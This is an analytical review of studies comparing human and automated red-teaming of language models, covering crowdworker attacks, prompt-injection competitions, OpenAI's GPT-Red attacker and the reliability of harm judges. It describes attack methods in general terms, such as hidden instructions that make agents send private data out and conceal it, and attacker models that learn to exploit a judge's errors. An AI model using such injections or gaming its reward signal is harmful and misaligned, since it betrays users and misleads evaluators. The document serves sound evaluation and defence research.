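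Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection overall, although the human-feedback model caught up with it at 52 billion parameters. The researchers had the impression that rejection sampling often kept replies harmless by making them evasive. Both methods still left many harmful replies, which an average can hide.

By the workers' own ratings, however, model size made no clear difference for any version, including the human-feedback models. Conversations that workers rated as successful attacks tended to have lower harmlessness scores, but the relationship is loose.

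The measure that does show a trend calls for caution, because the researchers trained the human-feedback models to earn high scores from a preference model and then used the same kind of score to judge how well those models resisted attack. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that such models should do well on this measure by design. A larger model that scores better may be safer, or it may be better at producing what the preference model rewards. The researchers also paired each assistant with a preference model of the same size, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger assistant from that of a larger preference model.

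Differences between workers could also have distorted the comparison. To limit this, Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. The main results held in a statistical model that accounted for each worker's average ability, the harmfulness of the worker's plan, and the labour platform. But this adjustment treats a worker's ability as constant, and workers may have improved with practice. The rejection-sampling and human-feedback versions could be built only after workers had attacked the prompted model, so the workers who faced them may have been more experienced. Greater experience would make those two versions look less safe than they were, but it would not explain why only one of them improved with size.

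### Fifty people wrote most of it

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 of their 324 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the other 17 through Upwork, a platform for freelancers. All were based in the United States. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

The researchers also estimated each worker's effectiveness from the harmlessness scores of the replies that worker drew out, and found that some workers were particularly effective and others were not. A success rate averaged over the whole collection therefore mostly reflects the few dozen people who did the most work, and it might have been noticeably higher or lower without them.

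Only 115 workers answered a survey about their background. Most described themselves as white, about two-thirds had a college degree, and none was under 25. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not examine whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

How the workers were paid helps explain what they wrote. Those on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed sum, between $7.50 and $9.50, for each set of five conversations they completed, regardless of the effort they put in or the quality of their attacks. The quickest way to earn more was to finish more sets, so some workers wrote a template and changed a word or two each time.

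Professionals in online content moderation advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay workers for their time rather than per task, mainly because quotas add to the stress of handling upsetting material. The researchers followed this advice for the people who later reviewed the conversations, and also paid the Upwork attackers by the hour. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but it does not reward a worker for finding a serious harm.

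### Experts and competitors

Most recent evidence about human attackers comes from experts rather than crowdworkers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier studies by type of participant and lists two that used crowdworkers, from 2022 and 2024, and twelve that used experts, all from 2025 or 2026. The list is incomplete, since it does not classify the workers of Xu and colleagues, but the shift toward experts is clear.

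Some of these experts know a subject, such as chemistry or medicine, and others know how to attack models. Subject knowledge matters because it can be needed to recognise a harmful reply. Anthropic's crowdworkers sometimes asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether the workers were qualified to judge the answers. A chemist could say whether such instructions would work but might not know how to get past a refusal, while an experienced attacker might get the instructions but be unable to judge them.

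*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI recruits experts. Staff first consider who might misuse a new model, and how, and then look for people with the relevant knowledge. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting autonomously or seeking power. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. The recruits may be individuals, academic groups or firms that specialise in red teaming.

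These experts often get more access than crowdworkers do. OpenAI may let them test an early version without safeguards to see what the model can do, or a nearly finished one to see whether the safeguards work. They may have open-ended instructions or a specific threat to investigate. They usually document each finding with the conversation, the type of harm and an estimate of the risk. This makes their reports useful for fixing problems, although the version they attacked may differ from the one users later receive.

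Ahmad and colleagues consider fair compensation necessary but give no rates of pay. They also note that early access can itself be valuable, since it may give a tester an advantage in research or business.

Competitions instead announce prizes and let people decide whether to enter. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran for about a month in March and April 2025 and accepted entrants from around the world. Entrants attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. The models were agents, meaning they could use simulated tools as well as converse. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, which entrants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

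The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a target. A prize for the total encourages competitors to find an attack that works and reuse it wherever possible, while a prize for the first success encourages them to work on targets that nobody has broken. Competitors have a reason to persist that Anthropic's crowdworkers did not have, but they are still likely to write whatever the scoring rules reward.

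*The Attacker Moves Second* reports a smaller competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Its entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use on each attempt, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers saw only the assistant's replies. If the entrants did better, it could be partly because they had more information about why an attempt had failed.

In a bounty programme, the organiser sets a difficult goal and pays people who reach it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes one that tested classifiers guarding an assistant. The task was much harder than getting one offensive remark. Participants received eight harmful questions and had to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. An answer counted only if it earned at least half as many marks as an unprotected model's answer.

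Even with a bounty on offer, some participants might have been using the free access for something other than attacks. When counting attempts, the organisers therefore excluded participants if the classifiers had blocked 5% or fewer of their requests.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) falls between crowdwork and competition. OpenAI's researchers recruited 127 remote workers across the United States to attack versions of its GPT-5-Mini model, with a bounty for each combination of model and type of task. Most combinations had 17 workers and a bounty of $510, or $30 per worker. The workers could revise their attacks after seeing the results.

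Workers made an average of 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against a version trained to resist such attacks. The researchers take this as a sign that workers put more effort into the harder target. That would contrast with payment per completed task, which gives workers no reason to keep trying when an attack fails. But if workers stopped as soon as they succeeded, they would make more attempts against a harder target even if they were no more determined.

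## Which finds harmful replies more often?

In the 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, the crowdworkers' opening questions drew offensive replies from the chatbot 11.7% of the time. Questions from attacker models did so between 3.7% and 42.3% of the time, depending on the method:

| Source of the questions | Replies that were offensive | Questions that were offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 35.6% |
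| 280-billion attacker, zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 280-billion attacker, few-shot (*T* = 0.1) | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| 280-billion attacker, supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.4) | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.35) | 27.7% | 19.5% |
| 280-billion attacker, reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.3) | 42.3% | 18.9% |
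| 7-billion attacker, zero-shot | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 7-billion attacker, few-shot (*T* = 0.001) | 13.4% | 36.1% |

The larger attacker did worse than the crowdworkers until reinforcement learning rewarded it for offensive replies. The smaller one matched them without any training, by imitating the most successful questions on its own earlier list. Its lead of 1.7 percentage points over the crowdworkers may be due to chance, since two equally good sources of 2,598 questions each can easily differ by that much. The 13.9% from the mildest reinforcement learning is only just outside the range that chance could easily produce. The two stronger settings are far outside it, but they also produced the most repetitive questions.

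A method that draws offensive replies at a low rate can still find many more of them in total. The half a million zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, while the crowdworkers' questions drew about 300.

### Offensive questions and inoffensive ones

Crowdworkers and attacker models seem to have found harmful replies in different ways. More than a third of the crowdworkers' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions, and the chatbot was much more likely to reply offensively when the question was offensive.

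For four of the sources, Perez and colleagues give enough detail to calculate a separate success rate for each kind of question:

| Source of the questions | Success rate of offensive questions | Success rate of inoffensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 24% | 4.8% |
| Zero-shot | 26% | 3.2% |
| Few-shot (*T* = 0.1) | 35% | 5.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.4) | 39% | 10.1% |

(Perez and colleagues label the last set of figures *α* = 0.3, but they only add up for *α* = 0.4.)

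The crowdworkers' lead over the zero-shot method came mostly from asking offensive questions more often. If 35.6% of the zero-shot questions had been offensive, and the success rates for offensive and inoffensive questions had stayed the same, the method would have drawn harmful replies about 11% of the time. This estimate is rough because it relies on only about 60 offensive zero-shot questions.

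Reinforcement learning also made inoffensive questions more likely to draw offensive replies. At the strongest setting, 42.3% of replies were offensive but only 18.9% of questions were. Even if every offensive question drew an offensive reply, at least 29% of the inoffensive ones must have done so too, compared with 4.8% of the crowdworkers' inoffensive questions. The attacker model had learned to ask about being invisible, a harmless-sounding topic that this chatbot handled badly.

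A filter that blocked offensive messages from users would have stopped about three-quarters of the crowdworkers' successful questions, but only about a sixth of the successful zero-shot questions. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and attacker models find different kinds of failure and should be used together.

### What the 2022 figures leave out

The crowdworkers' 11.7% probably understates how often they could have drawn harmful replies, because they had written their questions for other chatbots. The test also used only the first of the seven messages that a crowdworker could send, and some of those first messages were not attacks. The random examples that Perez and colleagues print include "Hello, how are you doing?" and "Hello, how was work today?", which a crowdworker might well send before attacking.

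The 42.3%, however, probably overstates how often the strongest attacker model succeeded. The classifier that measured its success had also supplied its reward in training, so the model could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The crowdworkers had no chance to do this. A second classifier not used in training would have been a better test. Perez and colleagues looked at other classifiers, including Perspective API, a public tool for rating toxic text, but found them inaccurate because they ignored the earlier conversation.

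Both problems favour the trained attacker model. They affect the zero-shot result less, because that method had no reward to exploit. The zero-shot method scored well below the crowdworkers, even though the crowdworkers' questions were out of date and often just the start of a conversation.

### Crucible: people with and without scripts

The three later comparisons test something other than offensive replies. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* uses records from Crucible, a free website where people try to solve security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a language model reveal a secret. The site confirms a correct solution with a signed code, so the results do not depend on anyone's opinion of what is harmful.

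Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 puzzles. 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the puzzles they tried. The main comparison counts each user on each puzzle as one case. Users succeeded in 69.5% of the cases where they used any automation and 47.6% of the cases where they used none.

Users used automation in 347 of roughly 6,630 cases, or 5.2%, though the researchers describe that figure as a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another. Users succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 cases where they relied on automation alone and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

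Crucible did not record who was using a script, so the researchers had to infer it. They divided each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten or fewer as manual. They then used a trained classifier and two language models to help label the less obvious sessions.

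Under these rules, whether a user counts as automated depends partly on persistence. Someone who gives up after three messages will almost certainly count as a manual failure, while someone who sends 2,000 will count as automated. A user with a fixed 2% chance of success per attempt would succeed about 15% of the time in 8 attempts and about 77% of the time in 72. More attempts alone could therefore produce a larger gap in success rates than the one on Crucible.

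Those two numbers are close to the real averages. The researchers report averages of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated session. The second figure can't apply to all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, almost twice the total for the whole site. Subtracting the manual attempts from that total leaves about 72 per automated session.

Automation's higher success rate does not seem to come from its use on easier puzzles. Users with scripts had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although several puzzles had only one or two automated solutions. It is harder to rule out that the users with scripts were more skilled, since users chose their own approach.

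One script failed 613 times to get a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table, then succeeded on the next attempt with a small change of wording. A user working by hand got a secret out of a different chatbot on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for scripted ones. This may be partly because users have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes.

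The "automated" users in Crucible were people who chose the strategy, wrote or adapted the scripts, and often switched back to working by hand. Crucible therefore compares people who use software with people who don't, and gives little evidence of how well a language model would do by itself.

### Five hundred competitors against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* makes a more direct comparison. Its scenarios come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office work, such as answering a question about a calendar. Each attack is a prompt injection, a hidden instruction that succeeds if the agent carries it out.

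More than 500 people entered the competition, and their results were compared with those of an automated search attack. In this attack, one language model writes variations on earlier attacks, and another scores the variations and suggests improvements. The software then chooses which attacks to vary next. The search could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

People and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios, where a scenario is one task with a particular model and defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But only three people attempted all 29. The best of them was roughly level with the search, succeeding in 75%, or about two more scenarios. The other two did worse than the search.

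The perfect human score is due in large part to the number of people. Up to several hundred competitors worked on a scenario, and one success by any of them was enough. The search ran only once on each scenario. The researchers believe it would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. They also note that people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

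As a group, the competitors needed fewer queries to the target than the search, which took 800 to reach 69%. But most individual submissions failed, as one would expect when beginners and experts enter the same contest.

The average success rate per submission is a poor guide to the strength of a defence. A defence called spotlighting marks the trusted text so that the agent pays more attention to it. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time without spotlighting and 43.7% of the time with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. The two challenges probably attracted different people, or people with different amounts of practice.

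The prizes may also have made the rate misleadingly low. Competitors earned more for shorter attacks, so someone who had already beaten the defence had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, many of which would presumably fail.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

The result most favourable to automation comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues announced that GPT-Red, an attacker model trained for prompt injection, had succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the company's GPT-5.1, while people had succeeded in 13%.

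Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red jointly with its defenders, a method called self-play. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In each round, the software picks an ordinary task for a defending model, such as answering a question from search results. It also picks one place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as a web page, an email or a file. It then gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender send private data to an outside address.

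Like OpenAI's earlier attacker for its browser agent, GPT-Red tests and revises drafts before submitting a final attack. In some rounds it also receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to its words, which can show that an attack is getting closer to working before it succeeds. Automatic checks then reject any attack that a real outsider could not have planted. If the attack passes, the defender carries out its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the task.

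Wallace and colleagues used an attacker model without this training to test whether revising attacks helps. With the same number of queries, revising an attack in response to the defender succeeded more often than making separate attempts, especially when the number of queries was large.

Self-play also made later versions of the attacker better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it had trained against but did worse against others.

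The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

### Is the human figure of 13% a fair baseline?

The human result comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, with support from AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on an internal copy of the competition.

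In its announcement, OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the 13%. That figure is too high to be the success rate per attempt in the competition, which was at most 8.5% for any model. It is also too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. That share was 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted best, so it must have been at least as high for GPT-5.1.

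The 13% may instead be a success rate for individual attacks that people had already tested. Competitors could try an attack several times before submitting it for judgement, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded across all the models. OpenAI could also have replayed saved human attacks against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues describe replacing the human-written attack in each saved case with a newly generated one, which fits this explanation. Many of the saved attacks had originally succeeded against other models, so they would have been static attacks.

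Either way, the 13% would be how often a single human attack worked, while the 84% is how often GPT-Red succeeded after testing and revising its attack. The difference would then include the benefit of extra attempts as well as any difference in skill.

Another of OpenAI's tests better separates the effect of training from the effect of access to the target. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The lead over people therefore comes from both access to the target and training. In a separate OpenAI test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept solving harder ones, which suggests that the training helps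 most on harder tasks.

GPT-Red may also have had more experience with its target. The scenarios were new to it, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5, which could have included GPT-5.1. Competitors saw the models under false names. GPT-5.1 also entered the competition late, which gave people less time to find its weaknesses, and it received fewer attempts than any other model.

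The competition's rules may have been stricter as well. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Among the models that resisted best, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the action also met the rules for the reply. The announcement does not mention this requirement. If OpenAI's copy did not include it, GPT-Red had an easier task than the competitors.

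Human attackers may also have improved since then. Gray Swan has repeated the competition five times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The attackers in OpenAI's comparison competed in the first round, so they could not have learned from the later ones.

Even so, GPT-Red was probably better than people at this task. Its 84% success rate against a major company's model is high, but the ratio of 84 to 13 is not a reliable measure of its advantage. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may come up with scenarios or types of attack that it would not generate.

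### Why the results point in different directions

The four comparisons measure different things:

| Comparison | Task | What counts as one case | People | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Make a chatbot reply offensively | One opening question | 11.7% | 3.7% to 42.3% |
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Solve a security puzzle | One user on one puzzle | 47.6% | 69.5%, by people using scripts |
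| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Plant an instruction that an agent follows | One scenario | 100% together, 75% for the best person | 69% |
| Wallace and colleagues | Plant an instruction that an agent follows | One scenario for GPT-Red, unclear for people | 13% | 84% |

The same attacks can have very different success rates depending on the unit counted. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, but 12.8% of submissions did. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, yet every scenario had at least one success. Against Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and 35.1% of scenarios. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, so a longer contest might have produced successful attacks in more scenarios.

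Even when few attempts succeed, the chance that someone will elicit a harmful reply can therefore be high. A developer who expects thousands of hostile messages a day needs the success rate per attempt to estimate how many will succeed. If a single success would be a disaster, the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeds is more useful.

The results also depend on which people a study counts. Crucible averages over everyone who tried a puzzle, including casual visitors, and 41.1% of its users never solved one. *The Attacker Moves Second* credits the crowd with a scenario if any competitor succeeds, so the crowd can succeed at every scenario even if no single member does.

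Automated attackers vary just as much. The search attack of October 2025 used existing language models and ran once. GPT-Red appeared nine months later, started from a stronger model, and had a training budget comparable to a commercial product's. GPT-Red's success doesn't conflict with the search attack's failure to match hundreds of people. It shows that software can improve a great deal with more training and computing power, but not how GPT-Red would fare against the same number of people on the same 29 scenarios.

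The target model also has a large effect on the success rate. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded in every AgentDojo scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries per success, and in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, with a median of 58. A study that ran more of its scenarios on Gemini would have reported a higher success rate for the same attack.

The studies differ most in their tasks. Only the experiment by Perez and colleagues tests for harmful replies in conversation, and it covers single questions to a chatbot that had a written prompt but no safety training. Crucible involves talking to language models, but usually to obtain a secret or get around a rule. In the two prompt-injection studies, the attacker must disguise an instruction as part of an email or a web page, rather than persuade an assistant over several turns to say something harmful.

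GPT-Red's success may therefore not carry over to conversation. Its training included attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help, some over several turns. But Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on such attacks, and their comparison with people did not include these attacks.

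## How severe are the harms, and who decides?

A success rate counts a rude remark the same as dangerous advice. Suppose one attacker gets a chatbot to call its user an idiot in 10% of conversations, and another gets it to explain how to poison someone in 5%. The first attacker has the higher success rate, but a developer would want to hear about the poisoning instructions first.

Perez and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested whether a chatbot would leak US Social Security numbers. The chatbot gave such a number in 1,006 replies, which contained 825 different numbers. Only 32 of these appeared in its training data, of which 31 looked fake and one may have been real. A simple count gives 1,006 failures, but the one possibly real number matters far more than the rest.

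### What the measures record

Perez and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is offensive, and they counted replies scoring at least 0.5 as offensive. This probability measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the offense. The highest-scoring replies include plain insults, but also the chatbot's remark that the world would be much better off if it went back in time and killed Hitler as a baby. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model therefore received the most reward for eliciting replies that the classifier rated most likely to be offensive, which were not necessarily the worst.

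The workers' self-ratings in the study by Ganguli and colleagues do not measure severity either, since a worker who set out to get a swear word and got one could fairly give the top rating of 4. The preference model comes closer because it learned to rank replies by how harmful they were. If an assistant's four replies score 1, 1, 1 and −3, the average is an unremarkable 0, but the lowest score, which the researchers used, shows that one reply was much worse than the others. On the real data, the choice between average and lowest made little difference. However, no point on the model's scale marks where harm begins.

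Ganguli and colleagues also asked workers how harmful the replies were and how actionable, meaning how easily someone could act on them. They saw no clear signal in the answers and did not report them.

Later studies often start from a specific harmful request and grade how far the reply complies. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a five-level scale from outright refusal, through partial help with caveats, to full compliance. Replies at level 3 or above counted as harmful. *RedDarwin* (2026) also uses a scale from 1 to 5, but counts only a 5 as a success, so it would exclude replies graded 4 that the first study would include.

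A compliance scale doesn't measure how serious the request was. Complete instructions for forging a concert ticket and for making a nerve agent would both get full marks. The scale may also ignore whether the answer works. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, because they were judging the model's willingness to help. The bounty programme in *Constitutional Classifiers++* came closer to measuring usefulness, because it compared answers with those of an unprotected model.

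Researchers sometimes collect finer grades and then set them aside, as Xu and colleagues did with their workers' guesses about how many people would object to a reply. For *ATTCK-R* (2026), two doctoral students in cybersecurity distinguished ordinary policy violations from severe ones. The researchers then merged the two grades because evaluations of this kind mainly measure whether a violation occurred. Merging loses information that a developer needs to set priorities, but it removes a source of disagreement between raters.

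### How far do people agree?

Ganguli and colleagues measured this disagreement on 1,000 conversations, half with the prompted 52-billion-parameter model and half with the human-feedback model of the same size. Three reviewers rated each attack's success on the scale the original worker had used. The researchers reported agreement as Fleiss's kappa.

Raters agree on some conversations by luck alone, and kappa measures how much better than luck they do:

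*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa equals 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. If two people each called 35% of attacks successful by guessing, both would say yes to 12.25% of attacks and both would say no to 42.25%, so they would agree on 54.5%. If they actually agree on 77%, kappa is (0.77 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.49. Fleiss's version extends the calculation to more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs.

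On the five-point scale, Fleiss's kappa among the worker and the three reviewers was 0.32. This understates their agreement, because the measure treats ratings of 3 and 4 as being as far apart as 0 and 4. When the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and everything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Among the reviewers alone, it was 0.55. Workers were judging their own efforts, which may be why they agreed less with the reviewers than the reviewers did with one another.

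Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. If about 35% of the attacks succeeded, as the workers reported for the whole collection, two raters would disagree on nearly one attack in four at a kappa of 0.49, and on one in five at 0.55. Such disagreement matters less if the same people rate both kinds of attack without knowing which is which, because a strict rater is then strict with both. A comparison lacks this protection if crowdworkers rate their own attacks and a classifier rates an attacker model's.

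Clearer criteria probably help raters agree. The two students who labelled conversations for *ATTCK-R* reached a two-rater kappa of 0.73 on whether a violation had occurred. They shared a field and were looking for policy violations, whereas Anthropic's reviewers judged whether a worker had made the assistant "say something bad". *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines harm through written safety policies instead of specific examples, so whoever writes the policy makes much of the decision that would otherwise fall to the rater.

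Agreement among raters does not prove that a definition is good. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a rule under which a reply is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Raters could apply that rule almost perfectly, even though it has nothing to do with safety.

### Answers that raters cannot check

A crowdworker without training in chemistry who asks how to make a drug can see that the reply looks like instructions, but not whether they would work. A long, confident answer could be useless because of one wrong quantity, and a short answer could give a trained reader the one detail they were missing. Adding reviewers does not solve this, because they may all lack the same knowledge and make the same mistake.

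Ganguli and colleagues, whose workers sometimes made such requests, suggest bringing in organisations that specialise in the subject, or letting workers flag attacks that need an expert to assess. They also had trouble assessing replies to a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to obtain personal information. Some of the addresses in the replies were invented, and the researchers could not easily tell whether Social Security and driving licence numbers were real, so they filtered out possible cases before releasing the data.

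The same difficulty affects checks on automated judges. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether assistants from several companies would help with weapons and cyberattacks. People labelled 600 attempts by hand to check the automated judge, which agreed with them on 89.0%. The judge flagged 2.3% of the replies that people considered harmless (7.6% in chemistry) and missed 23.6% of those they considered harmful (33% in biology). The labellers were not experts in these subjects, so some of the judge's apparent errors may have been theirs.

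### What is a flag worth?

Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the replies it flags if harmful replies are rare enough. The zero-shot experiment by Perez and colleagues is worth checking for this problem because the classifier flagged only 3.7% of replies.

Assume that the classifier catches 85% of harmful replies, and consider two possible rates at which it flags harmless ones. Both the 85% and the false-positive rates are assumptions. For every 100,000 replies, 3,700 flags would then break down as follows:

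| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are truly harmful | 3,214 | 854 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 2,732 | 726 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 968 | 2,974 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 74% | 20% |

Nearly all the replies are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong flags. A difference of two percentage points in that rate determines whether most of the flags are right or wrong.

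Perez and colleagues do not report how often the classifier wrongly flagged the chatbot's inoffensive replies. They give its accuracy on the human collection by Xu and colleagues, which was 84.5%. If 40% of the test messages were offensive, as in the collection as a whole, and the classifier caught 85% of those, it must have wrongly flagged about 16% of the inoffensive ones. Its false-positive rate on the chatbot's replies to zero-shot questions must have been lower, since it flagged only 3.7% of those replies in total. Answers to small talk are presumably easier to classify than messages from people trying to cause trouble. The false-positive rate on these replies was probably no higher than about 3.7%, but how much lower it was cannot be estimated from the accuracy figure.

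With the error rates Timm and colleagues measured for their 2026 judge, 39% of the flags would be correct. This figure falls between those in the two columns, though their judge worked on very different material.

Errors of this size also affect the comparison with crowdworkers, whose questions drew flagged replies 11.7% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 3%, about 77% of those flags would be correct, a higher share than for the zero-shot method because crowdworkers drew more harmful replies. False positives add roughly the same amount to both success rates, which makes the ratio between them look smaller than it is. The crowdworkers' measured rate was about three times the zero-shot method's, but after correction it would be about four times as high if the false-positive rate were 1%, and about twelve times as high if it were 3%.

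### How reliable are recent judges?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have compared language-model judges with people. Besides the check by Timm and colleagues, *ATTCK-R* estimates error rates from 300 conversations between attacker and target models. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, gives counts from 500 replies that people labelled without knowing the judge's verdict. The error rates vary widely:

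| Study | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *ATTCK-R* | about 12% | about 15% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% |

*ATTCK-R* converts its judge's two error rates into a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the attack success rate. That margin holds only if the true success rate is between 35% and 54%, where false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Against a well-defended assistant with a true success rate of 5%, the same judge would report about 16%.

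The *SARSteer* judge wrongly flagged 43 harmless replies, often because of their topic rather than what they said about it, and missed only 3 harmful ones. *SARSteer* therefore treats its success rates as upper limits. The limit may be close to the true rate for a weakly defended model, but it could be several times too high for a strongly defended one.

Long conversations are also hard to judge. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares two automated judges with people on multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe text, flagged many harmless answers. GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms but agreed poorly with people on two of the five target models. For those two models, two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30%.

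*RedDarwin* reports encouraging agreement between its judge and human raters. Two people independently scored 100 replies with the judge's rubric and agreed with its verdicts 95% and 96% of the time. The judge put the success rate at 47%, compared with 42% and 45% for the two people. The sample was small, though, and counting only the top score as a success may have made the replies easier to judge.

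*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports nearly the opposite. It compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four models attacked with five automated methods. On a subset split equally between harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench judge, for example, correctly judged 45% of one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

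The samples explain at least part of this contrast. The researchers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only replies that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This saved effort, but it removed most of the plain refusals, which a judge finds easy. The judges' poor scores therefore describe the harder cases, not everything a target model writes. Those cases still matter a great deal, because flagged replies are what a success rate counts. According to the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are the wrong way round, but the paper also notes that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.)

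A panel of judges is not an easy remedy. On some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

When the attacker model learns from the judge's verdicts, the judge's errors affect the attack as well as the measurements. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, between 26% and 80% of the questions that Perez and colleagues used for supervised learning would have drawn harmless replies.

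Reinforcement learning can make this worse. If one type of question draws a truly harmful reply 10% of the time, and another draws harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags 40% of the time, the second type earns about four times as much reward, so training steers the attacker model towards it. The false-positive rate then rises as training proceeds, because the attacker model asks more of the questions on which the judge is wrong. The strongest attacker model's questions drew flagged replies 42.3% of the time. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 3% or less, at least 96% of those flags would have been correct, but the judge's doubtful verdicts on invisibility mean we can't assume that it did.

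An attacker can also benefit from a judge's errors without learning anything. The best-of-N method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If the target refused all 10,000 and the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in a thousand, the search would still find about ten false successes. In one of the paper's comparisons, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

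The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flags that people confirm. It removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful replies that the judge missed, so it can only lower the rate. The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before declaring success. If 20% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flag has a 20% chance of being correct, and ten flags have an 89% chance of including at least one that is. In practice, replies to the same request tend to resemble each other, so a judge that misclassifies one may well misclassify the rest.

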